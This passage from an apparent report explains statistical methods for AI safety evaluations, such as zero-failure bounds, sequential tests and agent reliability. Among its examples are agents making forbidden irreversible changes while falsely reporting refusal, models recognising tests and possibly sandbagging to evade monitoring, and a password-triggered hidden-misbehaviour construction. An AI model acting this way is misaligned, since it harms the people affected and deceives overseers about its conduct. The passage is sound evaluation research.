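Grushin and colleagues collected their data before using the margins. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) certifies a margin during operation. The robot uses an imperfect model to predict how safe its next position will be, and it needs a margin to cover prediction errors. It starts with a large margin that is known to be safe, but too large a margin causes slow detours, so it tries to show that a smaller one, c, is enough.

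The difficulty is that the robot checks the evidence after every step. With an ordinary significance test, someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will get false passes far more often than the stated error rate. Trakas and colleagues avoid this by using e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and stay valid however often one checks them. The hypothesis here is that errors larger than c have at least a probability α at every step. The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

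1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 if the error was larger than c and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how strongly each observation counts. If the hypothesis is true, E doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

In their example, α is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Each clean step (one without an excess error) multiplies E by 1.05, and each excess error multiplies it by 0.55. E has to reach 20, which takes 62 clean steps if there are no excess errors and 74 if there is one. With a higher λ, E would grow faster on clean steps but shrink more with each excess error.

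The certificate shows only that the risk was below α at *some* moment before certification, and the risk may have risen since. In a test on simulated share prices, a certified reserve later became too small again. Before relying on the certificate, the robot therefore needs a known bound on how much the risk can have grown, based on how far its position and commands have changed and how much the disturbances may have shifted. It uses the smaller reserve only if α plus this bound stays within a final limit α₀.

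In 200 simulated runs through a maze at each of five settings, the risk never exceeded an α₀ of 30%. At one setting, the least cautious version of the method cut the average reserve by 48% and the average time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The most cautious version, which uses a cruder growth bound, cut the reserve by only 3%. Two existing methods, which control the average error rate over time, exceeded 30% at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs.

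A limit of 30% per step is very weak over a whole run. Trakas and colleagues show that the chance of leaving the safe region during the first m steps after the start-up phase is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)ᵐ.

The method controls the risk at each step well, but the per-step bounds still add up over many steps. With this setting's δ of 0.2, the total bound reaches 100% after five steps. Keeping it at 5% over 50 steps, with a δ of 0.01, would require an α₀ of about 0.0008. Certifying that α₀ would take more than 5,600 steps without an excess error, even with no allowance for growth in the risk.

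The rule for collecting evidence doesn't need independent observations, which makes it attractive for repeated audits of harmful agent actions. Carrying a certificate forward is harder, because the growth bound depends on constants much like L, and nobody knows their values for a language-model agent.

### How much agents vary between identical runs

Without such constants, evaluators have to measure real agents, most simply by repeating a task without changing anything. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does this for agents that call software tools. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.90. The arguments passed to the tools, such as a search term or a date, scored only 0.69.

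The differences in arguments had no clear relation to task success. This suggests that the sum of per-step noise bounds can be far too large in practice, since a reworded search term counts as a changed action. The evaluator could count equivalent arguments as one action, but only if the difference has no effect on the rest of the run.

The sequence of tools was more informative. Agents got 90.2% of results right where the sequence was highly consistent and 61.2% where it wasn't. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* therefore suggests using consistency as a sign of reliability when nobody knows the right answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) also found that consistent behaviour went with correct answers overall, in 8,000 runs where four models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per task. But its results on the hardest tasks are a good reason for caution,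 because 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently were consistently wrong. An agent that takes the same harmful action every time would also look reliable by this measure.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs per task. It reports that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. It also notes that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. The two hypothetical models with a 6% rate of harmful answers differed in this way.

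The difference shows up in pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. Averaged over tasks, pass^5 is 70% for an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks, but only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, for one with a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that even on a single task, multiplying the success probabilities of the runs is correct only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't.

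### Whether early errors make later ones likelier

A common estimate for long tasks multiplies success rates in the same way. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the formula assumes that each step succeeds independently at the same rate and that the model never corrects a mistake. They then tested whether the rate is constant.

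Their task was deliberately easy. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant success rate of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance.

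Accuracy could have declined simply because the text grew longer. To separate this from the effect of the model's earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but they too got worse after one with errors.

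Because the researchers controlled the history, this is strong evidence that errors cause further errors in these models. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the text helped the other models, while telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Adding numbers is much simpler than most agents' work, though Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in three more realistic benchmarks.

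*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence from agents that use tools. In one study, a tool call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too, with the model and task held fixed. In another, an agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded in 90.5% of its attempts to edit code, but in only 57.2% after a failed edit. The edit figures don't establish that one failure caused later ones, since difficult code makes every edit more likely to fail.

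Even an agent that reasons well at each step can go wrong by relying on an early mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes runs in which an agent forgets a filter in a database query and then treats the faulty table as correct, so its later work is consistent but wrong. The measure in the adding task deliberately excludes this kind of inherited error.

Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. In one example, an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague for information renamed its own account to the colleague's name, messaged the wrong person and then waited for a reply for 81 turns. A language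 model labelled the runs. The sample contains only failed runs, so the percentages don't show how often agents recover.

In the survival game in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from errors that the game reported, though often only after long trial and error. They were worse at keeping track of details when no error message prompted them. So whether errors fade or grow seems to depend heavily on whether the environment reveals them.

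A noise bound on the agents' action probabilities doesn't cover failures caused by something other than the agents' decisions. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the model and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent wrote.

### What dependence does to multiplied success rates

The sum of per-step noise bounds still holds under self-conditioning, because the derivation compares both agents after the same history and assumes the worst case from the first changed action onwards. Self-conditioning does affect estimates that multiply step success rates.

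Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step until its first error and a 10% chance at every step after that. Over 50 steps, its chance of making no error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60%. An evaluator who pools all the steps from many runs will find an average error rate of 2.9%, because the pool includes the steps after a first error, when errors are more likely. Applying that average rate to all 50 steps gives a 0.971⁵⁰, or 23%, chance of an error-free run, instead of the true 60%.

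| Over 50 steps | Independent errors at 2.9% | Errors that raise the risk of more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 23% | 60% |
| Three or more errors | 18% | 26% |

When errors tend to occur together, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs are perfect and more are very bad. Multiplying per-step success rates assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the danger if a single wrong action makes a run harmful and understates it if harm requires several errors. For a threshold on a dangerous capability, such as completing a cyberattack without a mistake, it makes the model look less capable than it is.

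Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If an agent succeeds at every step on half of its tasks and at 98% of steps on the other half, its average per-step success rate is 99%. Multiplying that average over 69 steps gives a 50% chance of success, but 62% of runs would succeed.

An evaluator can also err in the other direction by measuring the success rate only at the start of a run. In the adding task, models that were nearly perfect in the first turn failed within 15 turns.

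Recovery from errors can matter more than any of this. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run. If the agent never corrects an error, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 60% are still going, and nearly all of those are free of errors at that point. The formula pᴺ gives 5% in both cases, so an estimate based only on how often an agent makes mistakes can be wrong by a factor of ten.

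Counting the outcomes of whole runs, as in the 16 harmful runs out of 400, avoids all of these problems. Step rates are needed only to extend a finding to longer runs than the evaluator tested. There is a formula for this that doesn't assume independence:

chance of no failure in N steps = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N),

where λₜ is the chance of failing at step t among the runs that have not failed before. An evaluator who has tested runs of 50 steps can estimate the first 50 of these values. The rest are an extrapolation, and if early errors surface only late in a run, the first 50 values will be too low a guide to the later ones.

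## Tests that find no failures

If an evaluator sends a model the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench and the model refuses every one, the measured rate of harmful answers is 0%, and the usual standard error, √(0 × 1 / 520), is also 0. The bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0 because each redraw takes 520 results from a list that contains only refusals. Both methods estimate sampling error from the differences between results, so they give an estimate of zero when every result is the same.

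The true rate of harmful answers may be above zero even when a test finds none. A model that answers harmfully once in 500 prompts on average has a 35% chance of refusing all the prompts in a 520-prompt test.

### The rule of three

The exact binomial bound still works. With no failures, its sum has a single term, so the 95% upper limit u is the solution of

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

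For 520 prompts this is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174.

Taking logarithms of the equation gives n ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so the limit is about 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this rule of three for medical studies in 1983. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 3.7 for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The approximation is poor for very small tests. With five trials it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

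With a threshold of 0.5%, the raw margin is 0.5 points. An evaluator who trusts the bootstrap would report the full margin, but subtracting the exact limit leaves −0.07 points, so the result doesn't support the finding. A positive margin would require at least 598 prompts without a failure, before subtracting any perturbation bound. The limit assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 520 prompts rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

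### Standard intervals on small tests

Normal-theory intervals are unreliable on small tests, and an interval of zero width is the extreme case. Bowyer and colleagues measured how often these intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 evaluations. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions they contained it much less often, and some extended below 0% or above 100%.

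The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, most of them far from zero, but safety evaluations usually measure rates close to zero. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so it can contain that rate at most 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method initially treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the distribution of the true rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the evaluator calculates the limit from this distribution. With no failures, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which equals the exact limit for n + 1 trials with no failures. For 520 prompts, the Bayesian and exact limits agree to two decimal places.

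The Wilson limit is slightly lower, at 0.52%. A model with a true failure rate just above 0.52% would pass all 520 prompts about 6.7% of the time, so the one-sided error is larger than the stated 5%. For a safety claim based on zero failures, the exact or Bayesian limit seems the better choice, because the Wilson limit can make the model look safer than the test supports, and the other two are not much higher here.

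### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper limit shows which rates are compatible with the data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how strongly a clean result (one with no failures) should shift belief between two specific rates. One is an unacceptable rate p and the other is an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n independent prompts is

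Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of seeing no failures at the unacceptable rate divided by the probability of seeing none at the acceptable rate. Multiplying the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ gives the odds after a test with no failures. For 520 prompts, an unacceptable rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and even odds become only 1.3 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

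The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed for a required shift. The paper's results, with r at one half, are:

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of the unacceptable rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
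| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row uses the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by 1% to get 300. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough to meet the first three standards for a failure rate of 1% but none of them for 0.1%.

The paper derives the required shift in the odds from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, the odds that the failure rate is unacceptable have to fall by a factor of 100. Someone who already considers the unacceptable rate ten times less likely than the acceptable one needs them to fall only by a factor of 10.

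Because the required numbers grow in proportion to 1/p, any fixed budget has a lowest rate at which a clean result can meet the standard. If N is the largest affordable number of trials and τ is the required Λ, this rate is about

ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

A run of 100,000 trials with no failures can meet the weakest standard, halving the odds of an unacceptable failure rate, only if that rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. The paper doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this. It argues that if one is, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

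That conclusion depends on the choice of r, because the boundary marks where a test can no longer distinguish a rate from half that rate. By the rule of three, 100,000 trials without a failure show that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. This is enough to establish that the rate is below a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but not below 1 in a million.

According to the paper, at a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. That is correct, but both results favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%. A model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so even a single failure favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

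### The audit of eight test suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that the 5% standard requires to support a claim that a model's failure rate is below 1%, while XSTest has only 250. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, all 520 of AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 2,100 questions of the largest suite, a subset of SafetyBench, 12% of the time.

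Comparing two models is harder. In the paper's simulation, a developer has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level to show the improvement. The chance of detecting it was 15% with XSTest, 19% with HarmBench, 23% with AdvBench and 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures depend only on the size of each suite, because the paper assumes the same harm rates for all eight. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The audit therefore shows that current suites are large enough for claims about rates near 1% and too small for much rarer failures, but it doesn't show which suite is better.

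### What happens when the trials aren't independent

The calculations so far assume independent prompts. Suppose instead that the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten variants each, and that results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, and warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. Under this model, all ten variants of a template are more likely to pass than under independence, so the 95% limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.07%. If variants of the same template always gave the same result, there would be only 52 trials and the limit would be 5.6%.

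A test with no failures gives the evaluator almost no way to choose between these limits, because estimating the correlation requires seeing failures occur together. The paper's reporting template asks for a correlation "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but only the upper bound is possible here. The evaluator could take the correlation from an earlier model that did fail on the same templates, or report the limit for several values of the correlation. A Bayesian model for grouped questions, like the one Bowyer and colleagues use, also gives an answer, but here most of the information about the correlation comes from the prior.

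The problem is worse in red-teaming, where a person or program adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. According to the paper, a hundred prompts tried this way count as one trial because the attempts depend on each other. An independent repetition requires starting over with a different operator or random seed.

One good attack campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In an invented example, a campaign gets a harmful answer from 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of 9. If each fixed prompt has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer from an unacceptable model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five failed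 campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of 9. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough, and the evaluator needs to know how the method performs both on a model known to have the dangerous capability and on one known to be acceptable. Developers often build models with the dangerous capability, but the paper reports that they almost never publish the method's success rate on them.

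### Testing for the absence of a capability

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided hypothesis test to decide whether an evaluator can claim that a model lacks a capability. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at least as often as a threshold rate p₀. The evaluator may claim the capability is absent, meaning that the success rate is below p₀, only if the data reject this hypothesis. If the model fails all n independent attempts, the p-value is (1 − p₀)ⁿ, which must be at most 5% for the evaluator to make the claim.

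One paper found that several widely cited evaluations with negative results were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, a model might fail all 50 attempts at a task, and a policy claim might require its success rate to be below 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would also fail all 50 attempts 61% of the time (a p-value of 0.61), so even the strongest possible result from 50 attempts could not support the claim.

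A test can also be too strict. Under a rule that demands 299 clean attempts, a model with a true rate of 0.2%, one fifth of the threshold, passes only 55% of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the general formula for this chance, (1 − p)ⁿ for a true rate p. Allowing a few successes and running more attempts makes the rule fairer without making it easier for a model at the threshold to pass:

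| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 39% |

The last column shows how much testing it takes to establish a small margin. *KinyaMed* (2026), which describes a medical dataset, similarly calculates how many cases are needed to show that a system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. With a two-sided 95% interval and an 80% chance of success, the test needs 720 cases if the true rate is 0.2% and 2,470 if it is 0.5%. If the system makes no errors in the test, 368 cases are enough. An evaluator who plans for no errors will usually have too few cases if the true rate is low but not zero.

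Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It requires up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. The method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. As *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) sets it out, the evaluator chooses a threshold p₀ and a lower rate p₁ and, after n attempts with S successes, computes

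L = S ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

The evaluator declares the capability absent once L reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and abandons that claim once L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). α is the accepted chance of passing a model at the threshold, and β is the accepted chance of not passing a model at the lower rate.

With p₀ at 1%, p₁ at 0.2%, α at 5% and β at 20%, each failed attempt adds 0.008 to L and each success subtracts 1.61. The upper boundary is 2.77, so a model passes after 345 failed attempts in a row, and each success raises the number of failed attempts required by about 200. For a model with a true success rate of 0.2%, Wald's approximation gives an average of roughly 400 attempts. The smallest fixed test with at least an 80% chance of passing this model needs 628, so the sequential test uses about 37% fewer attempts on average.

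Stopping early saves no attempts if the model never succeeds, because the fixed rule that allows no successes needs only 299. The early-stopping test needs 46 more so that it can still pass a model after a success. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* also proves that stopping early can't make a test more powerful. Among all tests that use at most n attempts and are equally likely to pass a system at the threshold, the fixed binomial test on all n attempts passes acceptable systems most often.

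Evaluators usually test several capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this. If a model is exactly at the threshold on ten independent capabilities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that the evaluator wrongly declares at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of clean attempts needed per capability from 299 to 528. Whether the correction is necessary depends on the decision. Even without it, a developer who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests has at most a 5% chance of releasing one that reaches the threshold on any capability.

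For tasks that are too hard for current models, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the success rate from those. If a model fails a four-stage task in all 100 attempts, those attempts give an upper limit of 3% on its success rate. If it passes each stage 20% of the time when given correct results from the earlier stages, multiplying the four rates gives an estimate of 0.16%. As with the steps of an agent's run, this estimate is too low if some targets are easier at every stage.

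### Auditing an agent once

Tests of AI agents show clearly how a single run without failures can mislead. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine language models on 20 office tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems, for a total of 2,128 runs. Most tasks were repeated 8 or 16 times per model, and each run started with a fresh copy of the database. A program then graded the run without using a language model. It compared the database with its original state and counted the run as damaging if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task, such as deleting another customer's records.

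In the main task, the agent needed approval from a review board before changing a system, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. Models from all six families tested caused damage in some runs. Damage rates on this task ranged from 1 in 16 runs to 12 in 16. No model caused damage in every run of any task.

An audit that runs each task once will often miss damage that a model causes in only some runs. The chance of missing it is the share of runs without damage, which averaged 80% across the 13 model-task pairs that produced damage in the development data. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time. An auditor would need 18 runs of the task to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

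The 80% describes these pairs and not agents in general, because Khurdi designed most of the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, and used the development models to calibrate them. Five pairs from models held back for confirmation gave 57.5%, but Khurdi had set a minimum of eight pairs in advance and reports this figure as underpowered. Weighting the pairs by their number of damaging runs instead would lower it to 49.4%. These averages also understate the chance of missing rare damage, because a pair counts only if damage occurred at least once in its runs, of which there were usually eight. With eight runs, a pair with a true damage rate of 5% has only a 34% chance of entering the data, and if it does, its measured rate is at least 12.5%.

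The study's title is based on a test with no failures. None of the five held-out pairs caused damage every time, but Khurdi calculates that up to 45% of such pairs could still cause it every time. One run without damage shows that a particular pair doesn't *always* cause it, but five pairs are weak evidence about other tasks.

Running each task 18 times would usually have found the damage by Opus 4.6, so Khurdi's conclusion that audits before deployment can't certify an agent that takes actions is too strong. But an auditor shouldn't conclude from a clean run that the rate of damage is zero. If an auditor ran each of the 20 tasks once and saw no damage, the exact upper limit on the average rate would be 14%. The model's actual average rate was about 0.8%, well within that limit.

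A test can also miss failures if its grader reads only the model's messages. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused, so such a grader would have counted no failures.

### Conditions that testing rarely meets

More runs would have revealed Khurdi's damage because it could occur in any run. But testing a self-driving car only in dry weather would not show whether it fails in snow, however many kilometres it drives. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates the smallest error that any evaluator must accept in such cases.

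The calculation compares two models. One is always safe. The other behaves identically except when some condition holds, such as a certain kind of request or a date after release. The condition occurs with probability ε in each test and with probability δ in real use, and when it holds, the second model's expected harm is higher by L. The argument then has three steps:

1. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of m independent tests meets the condition.
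2. In that case the two models give the same outputs, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both.
3. Their true risks in use differ by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

Srivastava's bound on the expected error, for the worse of the two models, is

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

(The three steps actually support twice this value, because the two errors in step 3 add up to at least δL and so average at least half of it.)

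Suppose the condition holds for 20% of real requests and the second model always answers those harmfully. Its rate of harmful answers in use is then 20%, twice the running example's threshold. The table gives Srivastava's lower bound on the error in percentage points.

| Chance of the condition in each test | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
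| 0.1% | 2.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.001% | 4.97 | 4.52 | 0.00 |
| Never | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

More tests help once there are well over 1/ε of them. By the rule of three, finding the condition with 95% probability takes about 3/ε tests. If the condition never occurs in testing, the last row applies and adding tests does not reduce the error. The sampling allowance still shrinks with each added test, so the evaluator reports a more precise margin for the wrong situation.

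Srivastava shows that choosing each test in light of earlier results doesn't help an evaluator find the condition faster if the condition is scattered at random over all possible inputs. The guaranteed error in that proof is tiny because the condition is just as rare in use as in testing. For a large error, the condition has to be common in use but impossible for the evaluator to find. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct such a case, in which the model misbehaves only when the input contains a kind of password that the evaluator can't compute.

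These are worst cases, and Srivastava states that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Real conditions often have a structure that a tester can guess, such as a language, a topic or the presence of certain tools. The bounds show that an evaluator can't rule out a hidden condition by repeating the same kind of test, but they don't measure how likely such a condition is.

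*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives some evidence of how much test prompts can differ from ordinary use. On a similarity scale based on word frequencies, prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against 9,089 real user queries. Harmful requests should differ from ordinary ones, so this gap alone doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. The relevant comparison would be with real attacks, but the paper reports no known large public collection of those.

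Srivastava also considers evaluators who can look inside the model with a probe, a program that detects from the model's internals whether the condition holds. This avoids the bound above but requires data from real use and a known error rate for the probe. Even for a perfect probe, Srivastava gives a sample size of nearly a million for an error of at most 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. This part of the paper is less reliable than the rest, because the proof treats averages over the flagged inputs as if they came from the full sample, when the probe flags only a few inputs if the condition is rare.

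### Models that recognise a test

Safety researchers worry most that a model might detect evaluations and behave well only during them. In Srivastava's terms, the dangerous condition is that the model detects no sign of a test, and ε is the share of tests it fails to detect.

If the model recognised 90% of the 520 clean prompts as a test, only the other 52 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. If those 52 are a random selection, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. They probably aren't random, since the most blatantly harmful prompts may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognised all 520, the clean result would set no limit on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test. The whole benchmark would then be like a single template, because one decision by the model would determine every answer.

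To estimate this awareness, evaluators ask models to tell test transcripts from real ones, search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in the activations. None of these methods gives the ε that the calculation needs. A model can recognise a test without writing it down, and its ability to spot one when asked doesn't show that it does so unprompted. Recognition is also harmless if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A more useful experiment varies how realistic the same test is and measures how much the rate of harmful answers changes. This gives an observed spread, which a still more realistic test might widen.

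Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, raised this problem in its review of a risk assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewer agreed with the assessment's main conclusions, but largely because of prior beliefs. The reviewer considered the experimental evidence that the model couldn't evade monitoring fairly weak, because the model was plausibly often aware that it was being evaluated and the testers hadn't brought out its full ability. The model could have been sandbagging if it was misaligned, or could have underperformed by accident. Because this is a judgement of plausibility and not a measured rate, an evaluator can't convert it into a number of points to subtract.

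For this reason, UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, wants an argument that a model lacks a capability to include evidence that the evaluation guarded against sandbagging and under-elicitation (failing to bring out what a model can do). It considers such arguments good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in them should fall as results approach a danger threshold. A large raw margin between the results and the threshold leaves room for some hidden ability, but a small one can disappear if the model held back even slightly.

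## Threshold decisions by developers and public institutes

To show that a model has crossed a danger threshold (ruling it in), an evaluator needs a lower limit above the threshold, and to show that it hasn't (ruling it out), an upper limit below it. Many results do neither. In the running example, with 500 independent prompts and a 10% threshold, 30 harmful answers give an upper limit of 7.75%, which rules out a crossing before any perturbation bound is subtracted. With 70 harmful answers, the lower limit is 11.4%, which rules it in. With 45, the measured rate is 9% and the limits are 6.9% and 11.1%, so the evaluator can't rule a crossing in or out.

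Whether the model with 45 harmful answers then gets safeguards depends on who carries the burden of proof. It gets them if the developer must add safeguards unless it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but not if someone must first show that the model has crossed it.

The two burdens are also unequal for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's capability evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more. A high score can therefore rule a capability in without any allowance for this error, but a low score needs an allowance that nobody knows how to calculate. And while one genuine success proves that a model *can* do something, a run of failures only limits how often it does. (Leaked answers and cheating work the other way, since they inflate a score.)

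### What OpenAI meant by "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

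On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but gave no scores and didn't name the tests.

The announcement claims only that the upper limit, whatever it was, lay above the threshold. This says little about the model, since a developer that had run no tests could truthfully claim the same. The claim still had consequences because OpenAI acted as if it had to rule the capability out. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

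The claim changed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the Critical threshold. This claim rules the threshold in, and this time OpenAI published evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

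OpenAI's experts also had the model try to attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Attacking the operating system took less than 12 hours.

The outside firm Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the two results are treated as independent samples, they differ by more than five standard errors. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

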